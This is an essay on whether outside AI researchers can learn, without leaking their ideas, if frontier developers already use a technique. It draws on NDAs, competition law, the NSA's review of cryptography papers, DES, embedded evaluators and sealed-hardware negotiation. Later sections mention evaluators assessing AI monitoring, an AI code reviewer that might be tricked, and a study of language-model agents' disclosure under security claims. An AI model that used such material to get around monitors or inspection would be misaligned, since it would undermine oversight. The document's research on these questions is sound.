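If X says yes, meaning that it uses the technique in production, the outsider learns that the technique works at a scale she could never have tested. For example, if a Google engineer had confirmed in 2022 that the company's largest models used something like H3, that would have shown that such a design worked at a scale no university could afford to test. A follower that heard about the confirmation would have had good reason to use its limited compute on the same design.

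OpenAI has publicly given such a confirmation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as strong as OpenAI's o1, with a paper on how it had trained the model. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on social media and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Readers now knew that part of DeepSeek's published method matched OpenAI's secret one, though Chen didn't say which part.

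His remark probably did OpenAI little harm, since R1 had already shown that DeepSeek's method worked. An outsider who had tested a technique only on small models would learn much more from a similar remark.

People also disputed how independent DeepSeek's work was. That week David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence. DeepSeek could have trained on OpenAI's outputs and still worked out its own method of reinforcement learning.

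A developer can't keep its secret by refusing to answer only when the answer is sensitive. Suppose a single-actor frontier always refuses to comment when it has the technique. When it lacks the technique, it refuses with probability r and otherwise says "new". After a refusal, the probability that it has the technique is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4r)

If r is 0, the outsider can treat every refusal as a yes. If r is 0.375, the probability that a refusal means yes is 80%, which is her threshold for publishing. A refusal gives her no information only if r is 1, meaning the company never answers. Intelligence agencies follow this policy when they refuse to confirm or deny anything about a whole subject, including the harmless parts.

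A "no" can be valuable too, especially if it comes with an explanation. "We tried that, and it failed at multi-hop reasoning" could save a year of work for the outsider who asked, or for a competitor. A short answer reveals less, but someone allowed to ask many questions can combine the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from 1,024. A company that answered every academic's questions would have to worry that one of them was asking on behalf of a rival.

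### What others can infer from publication

Suppose colleagues know that the outsider always consults the frontier and publishes only if it already has her technique. When her next paper appears, they learn both how the technique works and that the frontier has it. This would give followers a stronger reason to adopt it. If the harm through followers rose from 1 to 2 as a result, publishing after a yes answer would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the value of a perfect answer would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

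Silence can be just as revealing. If she has announced a talk on faster state space models and withdraws it after speaking to Google, people may guess that she has something new and important, and they would know roughly what it concerns. IBM had a related problem with DES in the 1970s, when it couldn't explain the cipher's design choices without exposing a secret code-breaking method.

Readers can infer less if they don't know who consults. Suppose half of the researchers with comparable results consult the frontier and publish only if they hear that it already has their technique, while the other half publish without asking. Suppose also that each group has 100 researchers and that the frontier already has 60% of the techniques in each. Then 60 of the researchers who consult publish, and so do all 100 of the others. The frontier has the techniques in 120 of these 160 papers, so a reader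 of any one paper would put the probability that the frontier has its technique at 75%. If the author thanks a Google engineer for advice on whether to publish, the reader can be much more confident.

### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which someone promises not to pass on or misuse confidential information. Here the developer would need to promise not to use or pass on the outsider's technique, and she would need to promise not to reveal whether the developer already has it. Contracts designed for access to a company's models might not include both promises. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests something like a university-industry NDA for outside researchers who get such access, but that would mainly protect what the company shows them.

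NDAs usually exempt anything the recipient already knew or later develops independently. If Google tells the outsider that her technique is new and starts using it a year later, it can say that another team found it independently. She can't inspect Google's training code to check. Stephenson and colleagues argue that legal protection for ideas often fails because the injured party must detect the misuse, collect evidence and go to court, and would in principle have to monitor every possible use of the information.

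An NDA could still deter some misuse. If it lowered p from 20% to 10%, her expected loss from asking X would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 she expects to gain.

The contract could also restrict the outsider's own publishing. An NDA often allows the recipient to use confidential information only for a stated purpose, such as discussing a possible collaboration. If Google's "yes" is confidential, publishing because of it could count as a forbidden use. People who know her habits might also infer from her paper that Google said yes, which she has promised not to disclose.

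She could face another dispute if her contact volunteers a detail. Suppose he mentions that H3's Shift component works better when it stores four tokens instead of one, and the model in her final paper stores four. Google could claim that she had published its confidential information, even if she had planned the change before they spoke. She would need a clause allowing her to publish anything she already had, and explicit permission to act on the answer. She should also leave a dated copy of her manuscript with a third party before asking.

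### When both sides have the same idea

Arrow doubted that any law could give someone full control over an idea, partly because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely and tell it apart from similar ones. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act doesn't prohibit independent discovery, so Google and an outsider could both lawfully hold the same technique if each had found it alone.

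Once the researcher and her contact at Google have talked, it becomes harder to show that the two sides reached the same technique independently. If Google releases a model with her technique, she may suspect that it used her description. If she publishes, Google may suspect that her contact told her its method. Each side would have to prove what it knew before the conversation, and Google's evidence would be in files it doesn't want to show anyone. Even OpenAI, which could name the day it started its mathematics project, couldn't completely rule out that it had benefited from the pair's data.

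Lawyers at a developer have reasons to discourage employees from answering outsiders' questions and from listening to their ideas. An employee who tells outsiders "yes, we use that" without an NDA weakens the company's claim that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. An employee who listens to an outsider's idea makes it harder for the company to prove later that it found the idea independently. Many large companies refuse unsolicited ideas for this reason, or accept them only if the sender agrees that they aren't confidential.

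### Asking several rivals

Competition law becomes relevant when the outsider asks more than one company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Rivals can break these laws by exchanging commercially sensitive information, including through a third party such as the outsider.

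An outsider who asks X and Y the same question separately, for her own purposes, doesn't create an agreement between them. The risk of an agreement increases if she passes information from one to the other, which she could do by accident if she asks one company at a time. If Y knows that she approaches it only after X has said yes, Y can infer from her question that X has the technique. She could toss a coin to decide whom to ask first, so that neither company could be sure whether the other had already answered.

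The companies would take an even greater risk if they decided together that the outsider should withhold the technique, or that none of them should use it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. American courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The outsider would take less risk if she asked each company only about its own methods and decided for herself whether to publish.

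## What happened when cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA?

American cryptographers faced much the same problem in the 1970s. They published research on making and breaking codes without knowing what the National Security Agency (NSA) had already found. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States, and it keeps its methods secret. From 1981, cryptographers voluntarily sent many of their papers to the NSA to read before publication. This arrangement is the closest precedent for confidential consultation.

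### From a warning letter to a study group

For centuries cryptography had belonged mostly to armies and governments. In 1976 three academics proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

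In 1977, when Rivest was about to present RSA at a symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to the institute. He warned that the cryptography talks might expose the speakers and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, according to the computer scientist Susan Landau in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would support the speakers in court. The government did nothing, and the NSA maintained that Meyer had acted on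 his own.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't justify the order, say how long it would last or explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and much press coverage, the office withdrew both orders in 1978.

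The third dispute was about money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF that publishing the probable results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they apply to the NSA for support instead, but the NSA might then classify the research it paid for.

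The NSF eventually funded both. Adleman's grant required him to let the government review any result that might need classification, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest, saying they were unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment.

Inman had little legal power to demand more. In a public address quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, he said of the government's power over outside cryptography, "In candor, my concern is that the government has too little." By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. Inman could ask Congress for a new law, as he warned academics he might, or ask the academics to cooperate.

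### How the review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group. Most members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and one was the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered making authors submit all their cryptography papers to the NSA. It rejected this partly because it couldn't tell how much secrecy the agency needed. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the work, so they had to accept that need as a working hypothesis.

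The voluntary procedure they recommended in 1981 went as follows:

1. The NSA chooses the research areas to be covered, after consulting the technical societies.
2. An author in one of these areas sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returns the manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it would like, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees may appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of its members and the president's science adviser appoints three.

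Authors and journals could ignore the procedure, or take part and then refuse the changes. The appeal committee couldn't force the NSA to back down either. But its members would have top security clearance, so unlike the author, they could examine the agency's reasons. An author who suspected the NSA of exaggerating could get a second opinion without seeing any secrets.

Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, wrote a minority report. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to a working code. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for controls.

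Davida argued mainly that secrecy could make the country less safe. Banks and businesses needed good codes and would get worse ones if researchers held back results. Landau gives an example of the harm weak protection could do. In 1972 and 1973, information from unencrypted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain. Davida advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An NSF advisory panel took a similar view in July 1981, calling the review system "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research.

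### From 46 papers to 500

According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and decided that two of them had implications for national security. Everyone involved was satisfied with the solution in both cases. Landau counted 35 papers at about the same time and also mentions two, to which the agency suggested "minor changes". By either count, about one paper in twenty caused any difficulty. The American Mathematical Society passed on the NSA's invitation to its members without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit their work but never asked whether they had.

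These numbers don't count papers that authors chose not to send, or research that they never started because they expected trouble. Still, cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers may have been a third or more of the field's output since the scheme began.

The NSA was not entirely satisfied. It most feared what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through the system and do serious damage. It expected this danger to grow as more people entered the field. It also disliked reviewing a manuscript while a journal was also reviewing it, presumably because the journal's referees would already have seen any secret it contained.

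Landau reported in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that authors had submitted more than 500 papers to the NSA by January 1988. The NSA no longer gave exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least once, a researcher dropped a publication because of an NSA request. Landau found that relations between the agency and theoretical computer scientists were fairly comfortable by then, although some researchers thought that even voluntary review discouraged work on cryptography. The 1996 National Academies report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* lists the NSA's review of material for open meetings among the practices that provoked conflict.

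A case in 1989 justified the agency's worry about simultaneous review. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, on two fast ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But referees already had copies, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who distributed it. He pointed out that the work was neither classified nor paid for by the government, and that no law allowed the government to suppress it. It isn't clear when the review scheme ended, or whether anyone formally ended it.

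### The secret behind DES

While academics were arguing with the NSA about new results, IBM was keeping an old one secret. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. With technical advice from the NSA, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM didn't explain its design choices.

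DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit secret key, in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The result then passes through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

IBM had designed the S-boxes to resist a method of attack that nobody had published. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Suppose that a and b are the parts of the two messages that reach a certain S-box, and k is the part of the key that DES combines with them. The attacker doesn't know k, but it cancels out when he compares the two inputs:

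(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows how the inputs differ, but not what they are. Any such difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and there are 16 conceivable differences between the outputs. Some output differences are more common than others. If they were equally common, each would occur for two of the 32 pairs. But when the inputs to one of the S-boxes differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 for eight of the pairs, so the attacker can guess the output difference correctly with a probability of 1/4. By making such guesses round after round, he can predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. A pair that fits the prediction gives him clues to the key.

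IBM couldn't make the S-boxes perfectly even, but it could limit the unevenness. Coppersmith (1994) finally published the rules, which he had helped to write, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. One rule allows no output difference to occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Other rules make a small difference in the message spread to many S-boxes. An attacker's prediction that involves n S-boxes is correct with a probability of at most about (1/4)ⁿ. Coppersmith's team aimed for an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over 12 rounds, this makes n about 19 and the attacker's chance about one in 275 billion.

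IBM couldn't publish these rules without giving away the attack. Anyone who read that IBM had counted pairs of inputs with the same difference would have wondered what an attacker could do with such pairs. After talking to the NSA, IBM decided to keep the reasons secret, because the attack worked on many ciphers and knowing it gave the United States an advantage over countries that didn't.

Many outsiders took IBM's silence as a sign of a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages encrypted with DES. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated in 1978 and found that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The agency was still citing that finding in June 1992, in answers to a journalist published as *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). Outsiders could not independently check the denial until they knew about the attack. Coppersmith's explanation is more convincing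 because anyone can test the S-boxes against his rules. It doesn't answer the separate complaint that a 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

### Rediscovery

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Outside researchers began to find it in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Eli Biham were working on the method in Israel that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

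So IBM had known about the attack for 16 years when it appeared in the literature. The researchers who published it could have guessed that someone had already found it. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. Their attack broke an eight-round version in two minutes on a personal computer, but breaking the full cipher required 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. It would be a remarkable coincidence if DES resisted the attack this well without its designers knowing about it. Outside AI researchers seldom have such a good clue, because the strongest models are closed.

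The same test suggests that the designers of FEAL, Merkle's Khafre and several other ciphers hadn't known about the attack. Biham and Shamir could use it against FEAL and, at least in versions with fewer rounds, against the others. IBM's silence had helped the NSA keep using the attack against foreign codes, but it also meant that designers elsewhere built ciphers without a defence IBM had worked out in the 1970s. Davida had predicted this kind of harm.

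The review scheme gave the NSA no protection against this major result. Biham and Shamir worked in Israel, and an American agency could hardly expect scientists there to withhold their results for the sake of American security. Landau had argued in her earlier article that restrictions in the United States would not stop researchers in other countries from pursuing the same questions.

After Biham and Shamir published, Coppersmith revealed that his team had known about the attack all along. When they asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team knew, he refused to say, but repeated that he thought DES was still sound. Schneier (1996) reports in *Applied Cryptography* that Shamir also challenged Coppersmith to say that he hadn't found a stronger attack since, and that Coppersmith kept silent.

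His refusal is poor evidence that a stronger attack existed, because he may have refused all such questions whatever the answer. But many people had been wrong about IBM's earlier silence, and after his refusal they had to guess again. A developer that admits to knowing one outsider's technique would face the same follow-up questions.

### Four conditions

In 1982 Wallerstein listed features of cryptography that set it apart from other fields and would affect any attempt to use the scheme elsewhere. There were only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused problems. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself, so it could judge what a paper meant for its work.

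AI research is much larger than cryptography was in 1982. NeurIPS, one of several major machine-learning conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted more than 5,000, which is more than 50 times the number of cryptography papers in 1982. The NeurIPS authors are spread across universities and companies in many countries, and most have never met.

The size of the AI field alone might not rule out a similar scheme, because few authors would want to use it. If researchers consulted a developer about one in a hundred accepted NeurIPS papers, that conference would produce about 50 questions a year, roughly as many as the NSA handled at the start. But authors would have to recognise which papers needed review. MIT avoided this problem by sending the NSA everything, which is possible in a small field and helps when authors underestimate their results.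 An AI researcher who thinks her result is a minor improvement won't ask anyone about it, even if it turns out to be as important as the Transformer.

An episode with the US Army suggests that the reviewers' competence matters too. In 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on a way for a card to prove its identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The three had already presented the work at universities in three parts of the world and at two conferences in California. The Defense Department later said that the Army's evaluators hadn't known this, or that the inventors were foreigners. The NSA's cryptologists did know. After American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the agency, the order was lifted within two days,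 Landau writes. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had got it lifted, though the agency would not comment.

Frontier developers surely have people who can understand a paper on state space models as well as the NSA understood one on factoring, but they lack the NSA's overview. As the NSF's panel observed, the agency alone had controlled cryptography for nearly 30 years. It could therefore say with some authority whether a paper revealed anything the American government wanted to keep secret. No reviewer at one AI developer can do the same for the whole frontier, because several developers hide methods from one another.

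Nobody knows what share of AI papers would cause problems. The NSA could count the papers it objected to, though it later stopped giving out the number. For AI, people would first have to agree on what counts as a problem, because safety researchers disagree about how much harm speeding up the frontier does.

### A state agency and a commercial competitor

The most important difference is what the reviewer could do with the paper. The NSA wanted to keep certain results from foreign governments, so sending it a manuscript didn't cause the damage the review was meant to prevent. An AI researcher who wants to avoid speeding up OpenAI or Google takes a much bigger risk by sending either of them her paper. Of the three leaks that asking can cause, the leak of the idea may be the worst for her, though it was tolerable for the cryptographers.

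The NSA and an AI developer would also be tempted to make different mistakes. If the NSA was too cautious, it would ask authors to delete harmless passages, and the authors could appeal or refuse. It had little reason to approve a paper that it thought would help foreign code-makers. A developer, by contrast, may gain by saying that a new technique is already known.

The NSA was not neutral. It wanted to keep reading other people's messages, while Davida wanted codes that nobody could read. Researchers who declined to take part also knew that the agency might ask for a law, request a secrecy order on their patents or object to their grants. An AI company has none of these powers over an outside researcher, though it can offer her money, computing time or a job.

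Even the NSA benefited from reading the papers. Landau thought the agency had good reason to stay on friendly terms with researchers, since it could more easily "find out what the competition is doing" if they sent in their papers. The cryptographers could accept that because the NSA wasn't going to publish their results first or sell products based on them.

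## Can the question be answered with less leakage?

An outside researcher might use a trusted intermediary instead of asking a developer directly. The intermediary would see both her idea and the developer's methods, and report only a limited answer. It could be an organisation that already works with developers, or a program running on hardware that neither side can inspect.

### Industry bodies, regulators and government institutes

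Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research and exchange information about threats. It already connects the leading companies, but it answers to them, and the outsider wants to keep her idea from them. Its stated aims also don't include judging whether outside research is new.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute answer to governments, but they see only what developers agree to show them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the institutes looked for security flaws in OpenAI's products and tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic, however, declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even an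 institute that gets a model to test may learn little about how the company trained it.

Auditors and regulators with legal powers wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill, but so far their legal role has concerned questions other than whether a result is new to the frontier. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models. They recommend that developers give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence, but this too is meant to let others judge risk.

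The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what the outsider needs. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and key design choices, and the European AI Office can demand the documents. An official with files from every developer could in principle compare the outsider's technique with all of them. But the Act doesn't give the office the job of answering such questions, and the office's duty of confidentiality would probably stop it from telling her what it found. The files also describe models on the market, so they needn't mention a technique that a company tested and dropped.

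### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the secrets and publish evidence and conclusions about risk. An outside researcher who wants to know whether a result is new to the frontier needs much the same arrangement.

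Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The exception for architecture would stop METR from learning whether Anthropic uses a layer like H3. METR might be able to recognise a training method, because Anthropic says evaluators need to know how it trained its models.

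METR would still have trouble passing on the answer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may criticise these publicly without revealing what was removed. Confirmation that Anthropic trains its models this way would probably qualify for redaction.

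In November, OpenAI announced a narrower programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. An evaluator on that project could well recognise a new reinforcement-learning method, but wouldn't necessarily see other teams' work. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls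 short of Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify developers' claims about safety. Checking whether an outsider's technique is new to OpenAI falls outside that role. If an evaluator checked as a favour to the outsider, the search might reveal the idea to OpenAI. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. Both were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could log a search for "state space models" on such a device.

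METR has the broadest view of any evaluator discussed here. For one assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). But METR divides its information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which is "internally siloed" (METR's *How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so the person who knows Anthropic's methods may not be allowed to discuss them with the person who knows OpenAI's. The companies want more separation because they fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). That would prevent any one evaluator from saying whether a result is new to the whole frontier.

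METR also has reasons not to take on this job. An organisation that held several developers' methods and outsiders' unpublished ideas would attract thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data (METR (2026)). METR could also lose the access it needs for its safety work if an answer leaked.

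| Intermediary | What it may see | Whom it answers to | What it may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | What members share | Its members | What members agree to release |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not architecture | Its own organisation, though Anthropic controls access | Findings about risk, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material for their assigned tasks | Their own organisations, though OpenAI controls access | Findings about safety, without confidential details |
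| Auditors and regulators | What the law lets them demand | The public authorities that enforce the law | What confidentiality rules allow |
| Government institutes | What developers volunteer | Their governments | Results of safety and security tests |

None of them has a mandate to judge whether outside work is new to the frontier.

### Private membership and compulsory review

Under one proposal from the alignment community, a safety-minded developer, or preferably a consortium of several, would open a private research space to independent researchers. They could read unpublished work there after agreeing to keep it secret, not to compete and to accept limits on what they publish. A researcher could then check whether anyone in the consortium already had her technique.

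But she might no longer be free to publish it. The restrictions would put off academics, who need publications, and the proposal concedes that the remaining independent researchers may be too few to justify the added risk of leaks. Someone who proposed a similar plan had found that it didn't solve the problems of any specific person he contacted. Membership is also a burdensome way for an outsider to get a single question answered.

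Governments could instead require review before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how countries could enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Under one of the 28 mechanisms it lists, researchers doing high-risk work would submit their results before publication to a public authority, which would check that the work didn't break the rules. Unlike the NSA's scheme of the 1980s, this would be compulsory.

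Two other mechanisms on Scher's list bear more directly on novelty. In one, an AI system reads a company's code and reports only findings such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm", without showing human inspectors proprietary details. In the other, inspectors check that large training runs use only algorithms that were already known or are irrelevant to frontier AI. The inspectors would need a record of what was already known, including some of the companies' secrets, and that record could also be used to answer the outsider's question.

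Scher doesn't present these mechanisms as ready for use. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all the relevant code and that the AI reviewer was competent and hadn't been tricked. He also notes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. The authority would exist to enforce a ban, so its reviewers might object to her paper whether or not a developer already had the technique.

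### A sale inside a sealed machine

Stephenson and colleagues, whose model of the disclosure paradox ended with the seller revealing nothing, propose to replace the human intermediary with programs. These run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs a program on data which the machine's operator cannot read. Intel's SGX is one example. The sale works as follows:

1. The seller and the buyer each choose a program to negotiate for them. If either refuses, they are back in the ordinary situation, where the seller keeps quiet.
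2. The seller gives her program the invention. The buyer gives his a maximum budget.
3. Inside the machine, the seller's program shows the invention to the buyer's program, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the machine releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines, it deletes everything.

The buyer's program can inspect the invention before paying, but the buyer can't keep what the program learned without paying. In the earlier example, the invention was worth 0.8 with the buyer's investment and 0.4 without it. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the programs split the gain of 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.6. Both seller and buyer are then 0.2 better off than if the seller had kept her secret. If the machine is secure and the programs follow their owners' wishes, the only equilibrium is for the seller to disclose everything.

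Real machines have flaws, so the model also has a security threshold. The parties divide the secret among machines run by different providers, so that nobody can reconstruct it without k of them. Suppose that each dishonest provider has a probability d of getting caught, that catching one exposes the group, and that each then pays a penalty C. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

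Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − d)ᵏ) / (1 − d)ᵏ

If d is 0.5 and each provider faces a penalty of C, one provider can safely hold a secret worth C, and three can safely hold one worth 21C. To protect a training method worth $100 million, each of the three would have to face a penalty of about $4.8 million. If an invention is worth more than Φ, the seller discloses only a part worth Φ.

The paper isn't consistent about this threshold. The inequality just before the formula for Φ uses dᵏ, the probability of catching every member of the group, and gives only 0.43C with the same numbers. Under that inequality, adding providers would make the secret less safe. The formula for Φ makes more sense, but it also assumes that providers get caught independently, which seems doubtful if they all use hardware with the same flaw.

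Stephenson and colleagues then allow for mistakes by the programs. If the buyer's program offers too little, the seller's program rejects the offer and the deal is lost. If it offers too much, its budget cap limits the loss. When the seller's fair share is 60%, the buyer's expected gain without a cap disappears once errors reach 0.4, on a scale where the best invention is worth almost 1. With a cap, it stays positive up to 0.6. Both sides therefore still gain from using moderately unreliable programs, though Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that errors might grow with the complexity of the invention.

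### Do language models trust the sealed machine?

The seller gains from such a machine only if her program discloses information about her invention. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models in the role of the seller's program. Each model replied to a buyer's question about an invention it had to sell. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). Each of the ten models was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in total.

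The information given to the models about their surroundings differed between scenarios. In two of them, the model could call a tool that returned an attestation, which is such hardware's proof of which program it is running.

| What the seller's model learned | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
| It is in a secure environment | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and the attestation is valid | 0.468 |
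| It is supposed to be in one, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed 40% to 99% less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A valid attestation had no consistent effect. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify that they are safe.

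But the models that stayed quiet had good reason to distrust the unsupported messages in their prompts. Bottazzi and Park ran none of the models in a secure environment, and the attestations were fake. The experiment measures how models respond to claims about security, and a real deployment might give them better evidence for those claims. A real deployment would also be harder to study, because a secure machine that works as intended hides the negotiation from researchers too.

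### From a sale to a yes or no

The outsider doesn't want to sell her technique and would rather the developer never got it. She needs a machine that compares her technique with the developer's methods, returns only "known" or "new", and deletes everything else. No one has to bargain, so she could load her whole manuscript instead of using a language model to control how much is revealed. The reluctance that Bottazzi and Park found would matter much less.

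However, the developer would have to put in its secrets as well. Both sides of a sale use the machine because they expect to profit, but a developer gets nothing for loading its training code and experiment records to answer a stranger's question. The hardware also can't verify that the records are complete. If OpenAI had left out the work that became o1, the machine would have reported "new" with a valid attestation.

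A false "known" would harm the outsider more, but it is harder for a developer to produce because the developer can't see her idea and write a matching document. It could still fill its records with thousands of untested ideas, hoping that one matches. The program might therefore count only techniques with experimental results, and the developer might have to deposit a digital fingerprint of its records in advance so that it can't alter them later.

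The program can also misjudge whether two techniques are the same. Budget caps limit the damage from errors in a sale, but nothing similar limits the damage when the program wrongly answers "known".

Zero-knowledge proofs seem simpler, but they can miss the properties that matter. With such a proof, a researcher could show that she has a layer without attention that gets 99% on associative recall, and reveal nothing else. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. A buyer expecting a forklift might ask for proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little petrol, and receive an elephant. Similarly, a developer with a quite different layer that also scores 99% could sincerely reply that it already has the technique.

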